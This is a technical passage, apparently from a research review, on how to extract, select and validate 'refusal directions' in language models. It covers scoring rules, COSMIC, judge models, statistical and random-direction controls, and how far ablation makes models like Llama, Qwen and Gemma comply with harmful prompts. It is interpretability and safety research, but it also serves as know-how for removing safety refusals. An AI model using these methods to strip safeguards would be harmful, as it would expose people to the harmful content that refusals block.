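The choice still depends on the limits. If the layer limit were 0.9 instead of 0.8, C would win. If the KL limit were 0.35 and the other limits stayed the same, B would win.

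### The published scores

Arditi and colleagues report these scores for the direction they selected in each model:

| Model | Bypass | Induce | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.415 | 1.641 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.355 | 1.107 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.085 | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.246 | 1.885 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | −6.693 | 1.968 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | −11.14 | 1.865 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | −14.435 | 6.709 | 0.067 |
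| Gemma 7B | −12.239 | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 7B | −5.295 | 5.941 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.377 | 2.794 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | −4.565 | 5.191 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3 8B | −9.715 | 7.681 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.839 | 0.126 | 0.021 |

Even the weakest bypass score, for Qwen 72B, corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. The induce scores correspond to a wider range of probabilities. Adding the direction makes a refusal opening almost certain in Llama 3 8B, but only about 53% likely in Llama 3 70B. So for Llama 3 70B there is strong evidence that refusal needs the direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction is enough to cause it.

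Three other models come close to a limit. Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B have KL scores of 0.092 and 0.091, and the direction for Qwen 72B comes from the second-last permitted layer. Some results this close to a limit are to be expected from a rule like this. If candidates with lower bypass scores also tend to have larger side effects, choosing the lowest bypass score will favour candidates near the KL limit.

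Scores can differ between models even when the directions work equally well. Gemma 2B's bypass score is about 10 points lower than Qwen 1.8B's, possibly only because Gemma's first-token probabilities are more concentrated.

### How arbitrary the limits are

The limits are rules of thumb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues call the induce and KL thresholds "manually defined". An induce score of 0 is a natural threshold because it marks even odds, but there is no similar reason to choose 0.1 for KL over 0.05 or 0.2.

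Later studies have mostly kept the same values. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the rule in a study of written reasoning, gives a KL limit of 0.1 only as an example. Reusing the values makes results easier to compare, but it isn't independent evidence that the values are good.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates have side effects that are too large. The limits on side effects then leave fewer candidates to rank by bypass score, and a strict enough limit could leave none. A researcher who ends up with no candidate should report the failure or state that they relaxed the limit, since a direction chosen under a looser limit may have larger side effects than the usual limit allows.

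Sadeghi and Becker avoid a cut-off by comparing directions at the same KL, which is possible because activation addition has an adjustable strength. Standard ablation always removes the whole component, but a partial version, $x' = x - c(\hat r \cdot x)\hat r$ with $c$ between 0 and 1, would allow a similar comparison for refusal. It is simpler to reapply the rule with several KL limits, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which needs no further model runs because the scores already exist. A candidate that wins under all three limits is a safer choice than one that wins only at 0.1.

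The rule also doesn't compare candidates with random directions. In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used questions that three models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Adding a direction for "unknown" raised the share of these questions that the models declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. Refusal researchers could also test random vectors of the candidate's length.

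Random directions are a much weaker control for ablation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it should change almost nothing. A better control is a direction that activations project onto strongly but that has no obvious link to refusal, such as the difference in means between two harmless topics.

### What 32 validation prompts can support

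Thirty-two prompts are enough to tell a strong candidate from a useless one, but not to measure a score precisely. If the refusal metric has a standard deviation of 3 across harmless prompts, the mean of 32 has a standard error of 3/√32, or about 0.53. An induce score of 0.126 is then about a quarter of a standard error above zero. If the true average were 0.126, a new sample of 32 prompts would give a score below zero about four times in ten, and the rule would then reject the direction.

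Comparisons between candidates are more precise than the individual scores, because every candidate is tested on the same prompts. A prompt that is unusually easy to refuse raises all the scores, and this effect cancels in the difference. If the difference between two candidates has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.18, so a gap of 0.5 in the bypass score is probably real, while a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance.

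The winning candidate's bypass score also tends to exaggerate its effect, because the lowest of 130 noisy scores is probably low partly by chance. Refusal rates from so few prompts are imprecise too. If a model refuses none of 32 harmful prompts under ablation, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 9%.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues used 100 validation prompts of each kind, which reduces the standard error by about 43% compared with 32. Researchers who have only 32 can check how stable the choice is by saving the score for every prompt, drawing 32 prompts at random with replacement, applying the selection rule again, and repeating this many times. The choice is fairly secure if the same candidate is selected in 95% of the draws, but the exact layer means little if the selections are spread across five neighbouring candidates.

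This uncertainty affects how to read changes in the selected layer or position. Chhabra and Khalili applied the 2024 method, with 32 validation prompts of each kind, to compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, left the selected layer and position unchanged in all four cases. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, changed the layer, the position or both in four of five cases. They conclude that pruning moves the source of the refusal direction and link the change to reduced safety.

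Pruning may well have that effect, but a near-tie would explain the shift equally well. If two candidates scored almost the same before pruning, a small change in the model could reverse their order while leaving both directions nearly as effective. Rescoring the original layer and position in the pruned model would distinguish the two explanations. If the old candidate still scored almost as well as the new winner, the selected location would have moved without much change in how the model refuses.

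## Scoring candidates without relying on refusal phrases

Arditi and colleagues show that the refusal metric separated harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma 2B, but the metric depends on wording that other models may not use.

### Where the refusal metric fails

Many helpful replies also start with "I", as in "I can do that", and a refusal can start with "Here's why I cannot help". Siu and colleagues give both as examples of errors the metric would make. A longer list of tokens only partly helps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* weighs eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry" and "unable", against eight compliance tokens, including "Sure" and "Here". But "I" still counts towards refusal, and the refusal that starts with "Here's" now counts as compliance.

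A reply that opens with a typical refusal phrase may still go on to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of refusal, where Qwen3 1.7B declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The paper calls an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee", so it reports a judge's verdict on the reply as well as the first-token rate.

The metric also works only if the model refuses some prompts and answers others. If a model refuses everything, the standard filter discards every harmless prompt. Without the filter, any candidate could pass the induce condition, because the model was already likely to refuse. If a model refuses almost nothing, the filter discards nearly all the harmful prompts, and the bypass score would be low even before ablation.

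Reasoning models cause a further problem. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful prompts from two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

### How COSMIC works

COSMIC, the method of Siu and colleagues, scores candidates by comparing activations instead of using the refusal metric. The candidates are still differences in means, one at each layer for each of the last five template positions, computed from 180 harmful and 180 harmless prompts. COSMIC scores them on 100 validation prompts of each kind.

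1. At every layer, compute the cosine similarity between activations on harmful and harmless training prompts. Keep the 10% of layers where it is lowest, which is about three layers in a 32-layer model.
2. Run the model on the validation prompts without any intervention. At the chosen layers, record the mean activation at the first token of the reply for each set.
3. For each candidate, run the harmless prompts with the candidate added and the harmful prompts with it ablated. Record the same means.
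4. Join the means from the chosen layers into one long vector per condition, and compute the score below.
5. Select the candidate with the highest score among those that pass the side-effect and layer filters.

Let $\bar a$ be the joined mean for harmless prompts and $\bar b$ the one for harmful prompts. Let $\bar a_+$ be the harmless mean with the candidate added, and $\bar b_-$ the harmful mean with it ablated. The score is

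$$S = \cos(\bar a_+, \bar b) + \cos(\bar b_-, \bar a)$$

The first term is high when adding the direction makes the later layers process harmless prompts as if they were harmful, and the second is high when ablating it makes them process harmful prompts as if they were harmless.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with $\bar a = (1, 3)$ and $\bar b = (3, 1)$. Candidate A moves the harmless mean to (3, 2) when added and the harmful mean to (1, 2) when ablated. Candidate B moves them to (2, 3) and (3, 2).

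| Candidate | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.965 | 0.990 | 1.95 |
| B | 0.789 | 0.789 | 1.58 |
| No effect | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.20 |

COSMIC selects candidate A. A candidate that does nothing still scores 1.20, because the two means were already partly aligned. In a model whose harmful and harmless activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, such a candidate would score 1.96.

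Cosine similarity ignores a vector's overall length, so a candidate isn't penalized for pushing an activation further than a typical harmful prompt would. But the layers' relative lengths matter once they are joined into one vector. If activations at one chosen layer are five times as long as those at another, that layer has 25 times the weight in the dot product.

COSMIC keeps the KL limit of 0.1 and excludes the last fifth of the layers, as the phrase-based rule does. It also adds a filter for candidates from the last of the five token positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity scores for the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the scores for the last position rose sharply after that. Siu and colleagues think an edit at the last position can change the late activations of the neighbouring reply token without affecting refusal. They therefore find the peak layer for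 each of the other four positions and take the median of those layers, once for addition and once for ablation. They discard candidates from the last position whose layer is later than both medians.

The method needs about as many forward passes per candidate as the phrase-based rule does with the same number of prompts, so it saves no computation.

### Comparison with the phrase-based rule

Siu and colleagues compared the two selection methods on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge replies to 512 harmful test prompts with the direction ablated, and phrase matching to count refusals of 512 harmless prompts with the direction added. COSMIC was generally competitive with the other method and occasionally worse. Because induced refusals were still counted by phrase matching, the evaluation depended more on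 wording than COSMIC's selection did.

The table gives the token position and layer that each method selected for ablation at all layers. These choices are more informative than the success rates.

| Model | Phrase-based rule | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −5, layer 12 | −1, layer 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5, layer 11 | −5, layer 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5, layer 25 | −5, layer 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, layer 15 | −1, layer 15 |
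| Qwen2.5 72B | −3, layer 50 | −3, layer 49 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, layer 14 | −4, layer 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1, layer 23 | −2, layer 23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | −4, layer 0 |

In the seven models where both methods found a candidate, they chose layers at most one apart. One method uses only the first word of the reply and the other uses only activations, so this agreement is good evidence that the phrase-based choices weren't just a result of which phrases were used.

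On Gemma 2 27B, COSMIC chose a candidate from layer 0, where candidates should be zero apart from rounding because the template tokens are identical for every prompt. In the next experiment, ablating a layer 0 vector in this model produced no harmful replies. Siu and colleagues describe the model's harmful and harmless activations as unusually similar, which would explain the choice. If a candidate with no effect already scores close to 2, any candidate that disturbs the activations can score lower. The phrase-based rule returned no candidate, which is a more useful result. COSMIC could do the same if it required the chosen candidate to score above a no-effect candidate by some margin.

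### A model that refuses everything

Siu and colleagues then tested COSMIC on six models under a system prompt that ordered them to answer every message with the same refusal sentence. (Gemma has no system prompt, so they put the order before the instruction.) In one condition, they added the order only to the validation prompts, so it could affect which candidate COSMIC selected but not the candidates themselves. In the other, they also added it to the training prompts. They never added it to the final test prompts.

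The first two numeric columns of the table show the share of harmful prompts that led to harmful replies under ablation at all layers, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts refused under addition at one layer.

| Model | Ablation, validation altered | Ablation, both altered | Addition, validation altered | Addition, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% | 100% | 95% |
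| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 55% | 76% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 17% | 63% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 38% | 100% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

Changing only the validation prompts had little effect. Ablation results stayed within two percentage points of the normal ones in every model, and results with affine concept editing didn't change. Across the two editing methods, COSMIC selected the same layer and position as before in 10 of 12 cases. In Qwen2.5 72B, it selected layer 58 instead of layer 49 and the results were almost as good, so those candidates were probably close to equivalent.

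In Llama 3.1 70B, induced refusals fell by 24 points, even though COSMIC selected the same layer and position and the training prompts were unchanged. The vector should have been identical, so something other than the selection must have caused the drop.

Altering the training prompts as well had a much larger effect. Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5 72B then produced harmful replies to 17% of harmful prompts, down from 89%.

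The training prompts determine the candidate vectors, and the validation prompts are used only to choose among them. When the model refuses both harmful and harmless training prompts, much of the refusal component appears in both means and cancels when they are subtracted. What remains probably represents harm more than refusal. If none of the candidates is a good refusal direction, no scoring method can find one. But selection still works when the model refuses every validation prompt, because harmful and harmless prompts still produce different activations.

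This account fits the results by model reasonably well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a harmfulness direction induced refusal almost as well as a refusal direction in Llama 3, but much less well in Qwen2. Losing the refusal component of a vector would then hurt the Qwen results more, as happened here.

The improvement in Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because COSMIC also switched from position −5 at layer 10 to position −1 at layer 11, and a better location may explain the gain. With affine concept editing, the same alteration cut the model's result from 84% to 43%. The experiment also didn't test altered training prompts with normal validation prompts, which would have isolated the effect of estimation.

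Siu and colleagues present the test as a worst case for models that misrepresent their alignment, but instructing a model to repeat one sentence leaves its trained refusal behaviour in place. A model trained to refuse everything might represent harmful and harmless prompts less distinctly, which would give COSMIC a weaker signal for scoring candidates.

### Models that refuse almost nothing

For the opposite case, Siu and colleagues used five models with weak refusal behaviour. They had suppressed refusal in three by ablation, and outside developers had fine-tuned the other two to comply. The researchers used COSMIC to select a direction in each model, then added that direction with affine concept editing at strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

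At strength 1, the rate of harmful replies fell by 10 to 20%, with few extra refusals on harmless prompts. Higher strengths gave erratic results. In Gemma 2 9B, strengths 2 and 3 produced more harmful replies than no addition, and in one of the fine-tuned models, strength 2 cancelled the reduction seen at strength 1.

If refusal increased steadily along the selected direction, adding more of the vector should have produced more refusal. Siu and colleagues conclude that either refusal in these models isn't a simple linear or affine function of the activations, or difference-in-means doesn't capture it. Large additions may also push activations outside the range that the later layers normally handle. If they do, the results at strengths 2 and 3 are weak evidence about the direction itself.

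The researchers also had to manually restrict the comparison to layers in the second half of each network, to match the pattern in normally aligned models. They describe the 10% rule as a heuristic that may not generalise. The rule identifies where harmful and harmless prompts look different, which may not be where the model turns that difference into a refusal.

### Reading full replies with a judge model

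COSMIC measures how similar activations are, so the candidate it selects still needs a behavioural test. The alternative is to generate full replies for every candidate and have another model judge them. Llama 3 8B has 130 candidates, so testing each on 64 validation prompts would take 8,320 replies. At the 512-token limit that Arditi and colleagues use for evaluation, the model would generate up to 4.3 million tokens, whereas the whole phrase-based selection takes about 12,500 forward passes.

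A coarser search takes much less computation. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tries every second layer between 25% and 80% of the network's depth, keeps the 0.1 limit on KL, and picks the setting that performs best on validation data. In a 32-layer model, this leaves about nine layers. With one token position and plain ablation and addition, scoring the layers on 64 prompts would take 576 replies.

Judging the replies by refusal phrases would waste much of this effort. *Beyond a Single Direction* compares two classifiers with human labels for 50 replies from a reasoning model. Phrase matching recognised all the replies that complied but only 36% of the refusals. A Llama Guard model correctly classified 88% of the compliant replies and 84% of the refusals. These percentages imply 25 replies of each kind, so the Llama Guard model's true accuracy on refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 65%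 to 94%, but the gap between the two methods on refusals is too large to be chance.

The judge's definition of refusal affects which candidate is selected. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, which also counts a reply as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or specific. This is useful under ablation, because a candidate that makes the model produce nonsense gets no credit for removing refusals. Under addition, however, such a candidate would wrongly get credit for inducing them.

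*INSEP* (2026) avoids relying on refusal phrases by asking three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A separate classifier scores harm, so one model's errors don't affect both the answers and the harm score.

Researchers can run a large judge on fewer replies by filtering them with a small classifier first. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter judge only on replies that a small rejection classifier didn't flag, so the judge can't correct the classifier's false alarms.

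*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies each reply more carefully, as full compliance, partial compliance or noncompliance. It chose its judge by comparing two models' verdicts with human-checked labels on 100 replies. The judge's prompt is about 6,000 tokens long, not counting examples. Judging all 8,320 replies would take about 50 million tokens of instructions, so a judge like this makes more sense for a few top candidates.

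### Judging reasoning models

Judging replies is most important for reasoning models, where it also takes the most computation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five final replies for each chain. They scored only the final replies, using the StrongREJECT evaluator, and then built their directions from prompts the model consistently refused and prompts it consistently answered.

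Repeated sampling is necessary because a model can refuse a prompt in one sample and comply with it in another. For one request about identity theft, a distilled Llama model refused in all 15 continuations when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking the question, but its compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning began as its own attempt to work out the answer. With one sample per prompt, a candidate could score best because of how its responses happened to begin.

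The judge's verdict also depends on whether the model generates new reasoning while it is being steered. *Beyond a Single Direction* steered the same distilled model away from refusal on 100 harmful prompts that it normally refused. At the best layer, the model complied with 39% of the prompts when its original reasoning was kept, 70% with no reasoning, and 94% when it generated new reasoning while being steered. The last condition is closest to ordinary use, but it requires generating the full reasoning for every candidate.

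Scoring candidates from activations might take less compute. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a classifier trained on the first token's activation, before any visible reasoning, predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. But a classifier that predicts refusal in the normal model may be misleading under ablation, because removing a direction can change the classifier's output without changing the model's reply.

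COSMIC also takes its activations from the first token, and Siu and colleagues tested it only on models that reply directly. That token may be a poor choice for distilled reasoning models. Yang and colleagues found that, on harmful prompts, projections onto refusal vectors at that token were lower in these models than in matching chat models, although the size of the difference varied widely between models.

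A reasonable compromise is to use activations to shorten the list of candidates and a judge to choose from those left. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the geometry of activations to narrow the search over layers. This helped for most of its 20 concepts, and the benefit was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, where it excluded the most layers. For a reasoning model, judging five finalists on 64 prompts with five samples per prompt takes 1,600 replies, compared with 41,600 for all 130 candidates.

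## Checking the selected direction on new prompts

The selected direction's validation scores probably overstate how well it works, because those scores were used to select it from many candidates. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, each with a true bypass score of −9, and chance shifts each measured score independently by about 0.5. The lowest of the ten measured scores will average about −9.8, but that candidate's expected score on new prompts is still −9.

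A gap of 0.8 hardly matters when refusal is already this unlikely. The larger concern is that the bypass and induce scores depend only on the reply's first token, so a test on new prompts should also evaluate full replies.

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, privacy and disinformation. They tested addition on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models always generated the most probable next token. The harmless training prompts also came from Alpaca, so only the harmful half of the test used a new dataset.

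### Two scores for each reply

The refusal score is 1 if any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", appears anywhere in the reply, and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels the reply safe, and 0 if unsafe.

The two scores can disagree. With the direction removed, Llama 3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by offering to help and then explaining that the Earth is round. The reply had no refusal phrase and no harmful content. Gemma 7B answered a dangerous request with confident instructions that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. Qwen 72B, in contrast, opened with a standard refusal and then gave harmful content. Phrase matching alone would count the first two replies as successful removals of refusal and the third as a failure.

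### The result for Llama 3 8B

Ablation lowered the average refusal score in Llama 3 8B from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Only one of the 100 replies contained a refusal phrase, but 15 were safe, so at least 14 neither refused nor contained harmful content. Some of these may resemble the flat-Earth reply.

The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

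$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts, this gives a standard error of 0.022 for a score of 0.95, 0.036 for 0.15 and 0.010 for 0.01. The largest possible value is 0.05, at a score of 0.5. The drop in refusals is therefore far too large to be due to chance. But subtracting the vector gave a safety score of 0.16 instead of 0.15, a difference of one reply, which is too small to show which intervention is stronger.

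The standard error formula works poorly for refusal rates near 0% or 100%. Two standard errors either side of 1% gives a range from −1% to 3%, but a refusal rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Neither range accounts for classifier errors or the variation from extracting the direction from different training prompts.

### Side effects

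Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on all 13 models to find out what else ablation changes. They used an implementation that is mathematically equivalent to ablation. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 3 8B and the range of changes across all the models.

| Test | Normal | Ablated | Change across 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 65.0 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
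| ARC (science questions) | 62.4 | 62.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.5 | 75.9 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag (completing a passage) | 82.1 | 79.6 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 75.9 | 74.3 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 48.3 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

On the first five tests, most changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exceptions are Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost a little over one point each on MMLU and WinoGrande. These tests ran without the chat template, so they may miss damage that appears only in conversation.

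Ablating the direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in every model. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where refusing and correcting a false belief are closely related. Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise when asked why the government hides the truth about alien spacecraft, but after ablation it suggested reasons for the secrecy. The direction may therefore affect how often the model contradicts a user, as well as how often it refuses.

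Standard tests can also miss side effects on related abilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604. Ablating matched random directions left it at about 0.747, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. In OLMo 3 7B, accuracy barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73.

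Cross-entropy loss gives a more sensitive measure of general damage. These are the losses for Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text:

| Text | Normal | Ablated | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.469 |
| Alpaca replies | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.912 |
| The model's own replies | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |

The rise in loss on the model's own replies means that each token became about 2% less probable on average (a geometric mean) under ablation and about 22% less probable under subtraction. The Alpaca replies show no such damage from subtraction, so someone who measured loss only on those replies could conclude that subtraction is less damaging than ablation.

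As in the earlier worked example, subtraction pushes harmless activations outside their normal range because it moves every activation by the full length of the vector. Ablation moves each activation only by the size of its projection onto the direction.

This explanation requires harmless activations to have small projections, which isn't true at every layer. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's activations and each layer's own refusal direction. Over layers 22 to 30, it averaged −0.38 for harmless prompts and 0.37 for harmful ones. Ablating those directions would change the activations for both kinds of prompt by about the same proportion of their length.

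### Random directions

The simplest control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If adding them also causes refusals, the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction.

Random directions usually have little effect on refusal. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, found little or no effect in five of six models when the plane was made from two random directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend in how often Qwen3 4B declined to answer as the strength of a random direction increased, although this control used only one run of generated replies.

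But random directions can also affect the outcome. In an experiment on steering stories, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at its two highest strengths. The chosen direction still had much larger effects, but comparing it only with the unmodified model would not have revealed the random direction's effect. A control can also overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a harm direction flipped 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's judgements in one experiment. In a repeat with matched vector lengths and a random control, it flipped none.

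One random direction is too few for a statistical test. If $k$ of $B$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With one random direction, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Using fewer can still show how much the result depends on which random direction is chosen. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, and its main standardized effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them.

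Beating random directions doesn't show that the selected direction is the only good one, or even the best. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with mistaken users. They scaled every direction to cause a similar KL divergence on unrelated prompts. None of 320 random directions matched the vector's effect of 4.23, though their average effect was 1.12, about a quarter as large. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector achieved 73% of its effect on average.

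### Shuffled labels

A researcher can test the extraction itself by assigning the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random and computing the difference in means again. Unlike a random vector, this control keeps the same prompts, activations and arithmetic, but it removes the systematic link to harm. If the resulting vectors work as well as the original, the effect doesn't depend on the labels. Since the researcher chose the original direction by searching over layers and positions, the fairest comparison repeats that search for every shuffle.

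However, a shuffled direction can still resemble the real one. One shuffled group will usually contain more harmful prompts than the other by chance, so part of the real difference remains. Luo and colleagues swapped the labels at random within each pair of prompts and found that 25.3% of the resulting directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it.

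More prompts don't solve this. Let $d_i$ be the activation difference for pair $i$, and $u$ the unit vector along the average difference. The typical size of the cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. With more pairs, the leftover real difference shrinks, but the noise shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio stays the same. In the earlier example with a true difference of length 10 and a total variance of 400 on each side, pairing the prompts at random gives a ratio of about 10/√(100 + 800), or 0.33. That is about 20 times the typical cosine for a purely random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

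A researcher can reduce the problem by putting equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each shuffled group, which cancels the average difference between them. Luo and colleagues used a similar balanced design in a later experiment. Reporting the cosine for every shuffled direction also helps and needs no further model runs.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied both controls to refusal in models that accept images. It shuffled labels within each category of prompt, so differences between categories couldn't explain the result. The paper claims specificity only for two of seven instruction settings and only for the one random seed used for the controls.

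### Random directions with the same covariance

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and ordinary random vectors usually have only small components along the high-variation directions. For example, if 10 of 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.5, projections on a random unit vector typically have a standard deviation of about 1.1.

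A covariance-matched control uses random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then scaled to length one. In this example, these vectors point mostly along the ten large coordinates, and projections on them have a typical standard deviation of about 18. The control tests whether a change in projection is specific to refusal or would appear along any direction in which activations vary a lot. It is also a stricter comparison for ablation, because ablating one of these vectors usually changes the activations substantially.

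Reblitz-Richardson used this control on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Inserting an argument that a request was benign into the model's reasoning made it comply with 6 of 10 requests it normally refused. Moving from the weakest to the strongest argument also shifted the refusal projection towards compliance by about one standard deviation. Projections onto about one in five of 500 covariance-matched directions shifted further, so the shift wasn't specific to refusal and isn't good evidence that the argument worked through the refusal direction.

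Jailbreak studies that rely on a fall in the refusal projection need the same check. Arditi and colleagues compared a nonsense suffix with random suffixes, which controls for the effect of adding text. The comparison doesn't show that the projection onto the refusal direction changed more than projections onto other directions did.

### How many prompts a projection estimate needs

Huang and colleagues measured how much an average projection depends on the number of test prompts. They kept the refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B fixed and drew 1,000 random subsets of various sizes from pools of 200 prompts. For each subset, they averaged the cosine similarity over layers 22 to 30. The last column shows the result of applying the usual square-root rule to their single-prompt figures.

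| Prompt type | Standard deviation with 1 prompt | With 11 prompts | Prompts needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.053 | 0.015 | 28 |
| Harmful | 0.062 | 0.018 | 39 |
| Jailbreak | 0.147 | 0.042 | 216 |

Eleven prompts of each kind are more than enough to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, whose averages differ by about 0.75. The averages for harmful and jailbreak prompts differ by only 0.14, which is about three standard errors with 11 prompts of each kind. Comparing two jailbreaks with similar effects could take hundreds of prompts because jailbreak prompts vary so much.

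The study also measured how much a direction's score rises when it is tested on the prompts used to extract it. Across five prompt sets, the combined score for harmful and jailbreak prompts averaged 0.298 on the set used for extraction and 0.287 on a different set. This 4% difference is modest, but it was measured in one model and only for projections.

Measuring the projection precisely doesn't replace testing the model's replies. Two fine-tuned Llama variants had similar average alignments with the refusal direction on harmful prompts, 0.064 and 0.088, but in a separate benchmark one complied with 94% of harmful requests and the other with 36%.

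### A checklist for a published extraction

1. The test prompts played no part in extraction or selection, and at least some come from a different source.
2. The researchers scored full replies for both refusal and harmful content, and read a sample where the scores disagree.
3. They tested ablation on harmful prompts and addition on harmless ones, with the number of prompts and an interval for each rate.
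4. They measured side effects in the chat format, including on abilities close to refusal, such as correcting false claims.
5. They fixed the strength of any added vector before seeing the test results.
6. They compared addition with at least 19 random directions of matched strength, and reported how similar any shuffled-label directions were to the real one.
7. They used covariance-matched directions to support any claim that rests on a change in projection.

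## How the result differs between model families

Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in all 13 of their models, but adding it had a stronger effect in some families than in others. Part of the difference corresponds to the training method. Developers trained the Qwen and Yi models to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. The six fine-tuned models had induce scores of 1.1 to 2.0. Six of the seven others scored 2.8 to 7.7, and the seventh, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.126.

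The differences in results between families may not come from the training method, because each family used only one method, and families also differ in their data, chat templates and usual refusal wording. System prompts also change the measured effect in some families, such as Llama 2, but hardly change it in others, such as Qwen.

### Newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models

Siu and colleagues used COSMIC to select refusal directions in newer models and compared two ways of applying them. Linear editing uses standard ablation and addition. Affine editing works at one layer and removes refusal by setting the projection onto the direction to its average on harmless prompts.

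The first two columns of results give the share of harmful prompts that led to harmful replies when the researchers suppressed the direction. The last two give the share of harmless prompts that the model refused when they added it. The figures combine the paper's scores for altered prompts with its reported changes from normal conditions, so they may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Model | Suppressed, linear | Suppressed, affine | Added, linear | Added, affine |
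|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 78% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 81% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% | 57% | 69% | 63% |
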